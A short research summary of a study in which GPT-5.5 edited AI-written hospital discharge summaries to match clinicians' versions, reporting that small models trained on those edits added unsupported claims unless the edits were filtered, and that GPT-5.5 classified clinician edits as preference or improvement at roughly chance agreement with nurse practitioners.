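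To test the effect on training, Jeong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 edit AI-written hospital summaries to match summaries by clinicians. Three small models trained on these edits included more of what clinicians would write, but also more claims the patient's records didn't support. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays and found the untrained model's version better supported in eight. When the researchers removed the unsupported edits before training, the trained model did at least as well as the untrained one in nine of the ten. The edits were partly synthetic, so the size of the effect may differ with real ones.

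Separating personal preferences from general improvements was harder. GPT-5.5 labelled 25 of these edits as one or the other, and its labels matched the majority view of three nurse practitioners on 13, about the rate expected by chance. All three practitioners agreed on only 16. An agent that turns a clinician's edit into a rule about that clinician has to make the same distinction, usually without anyone to check it.
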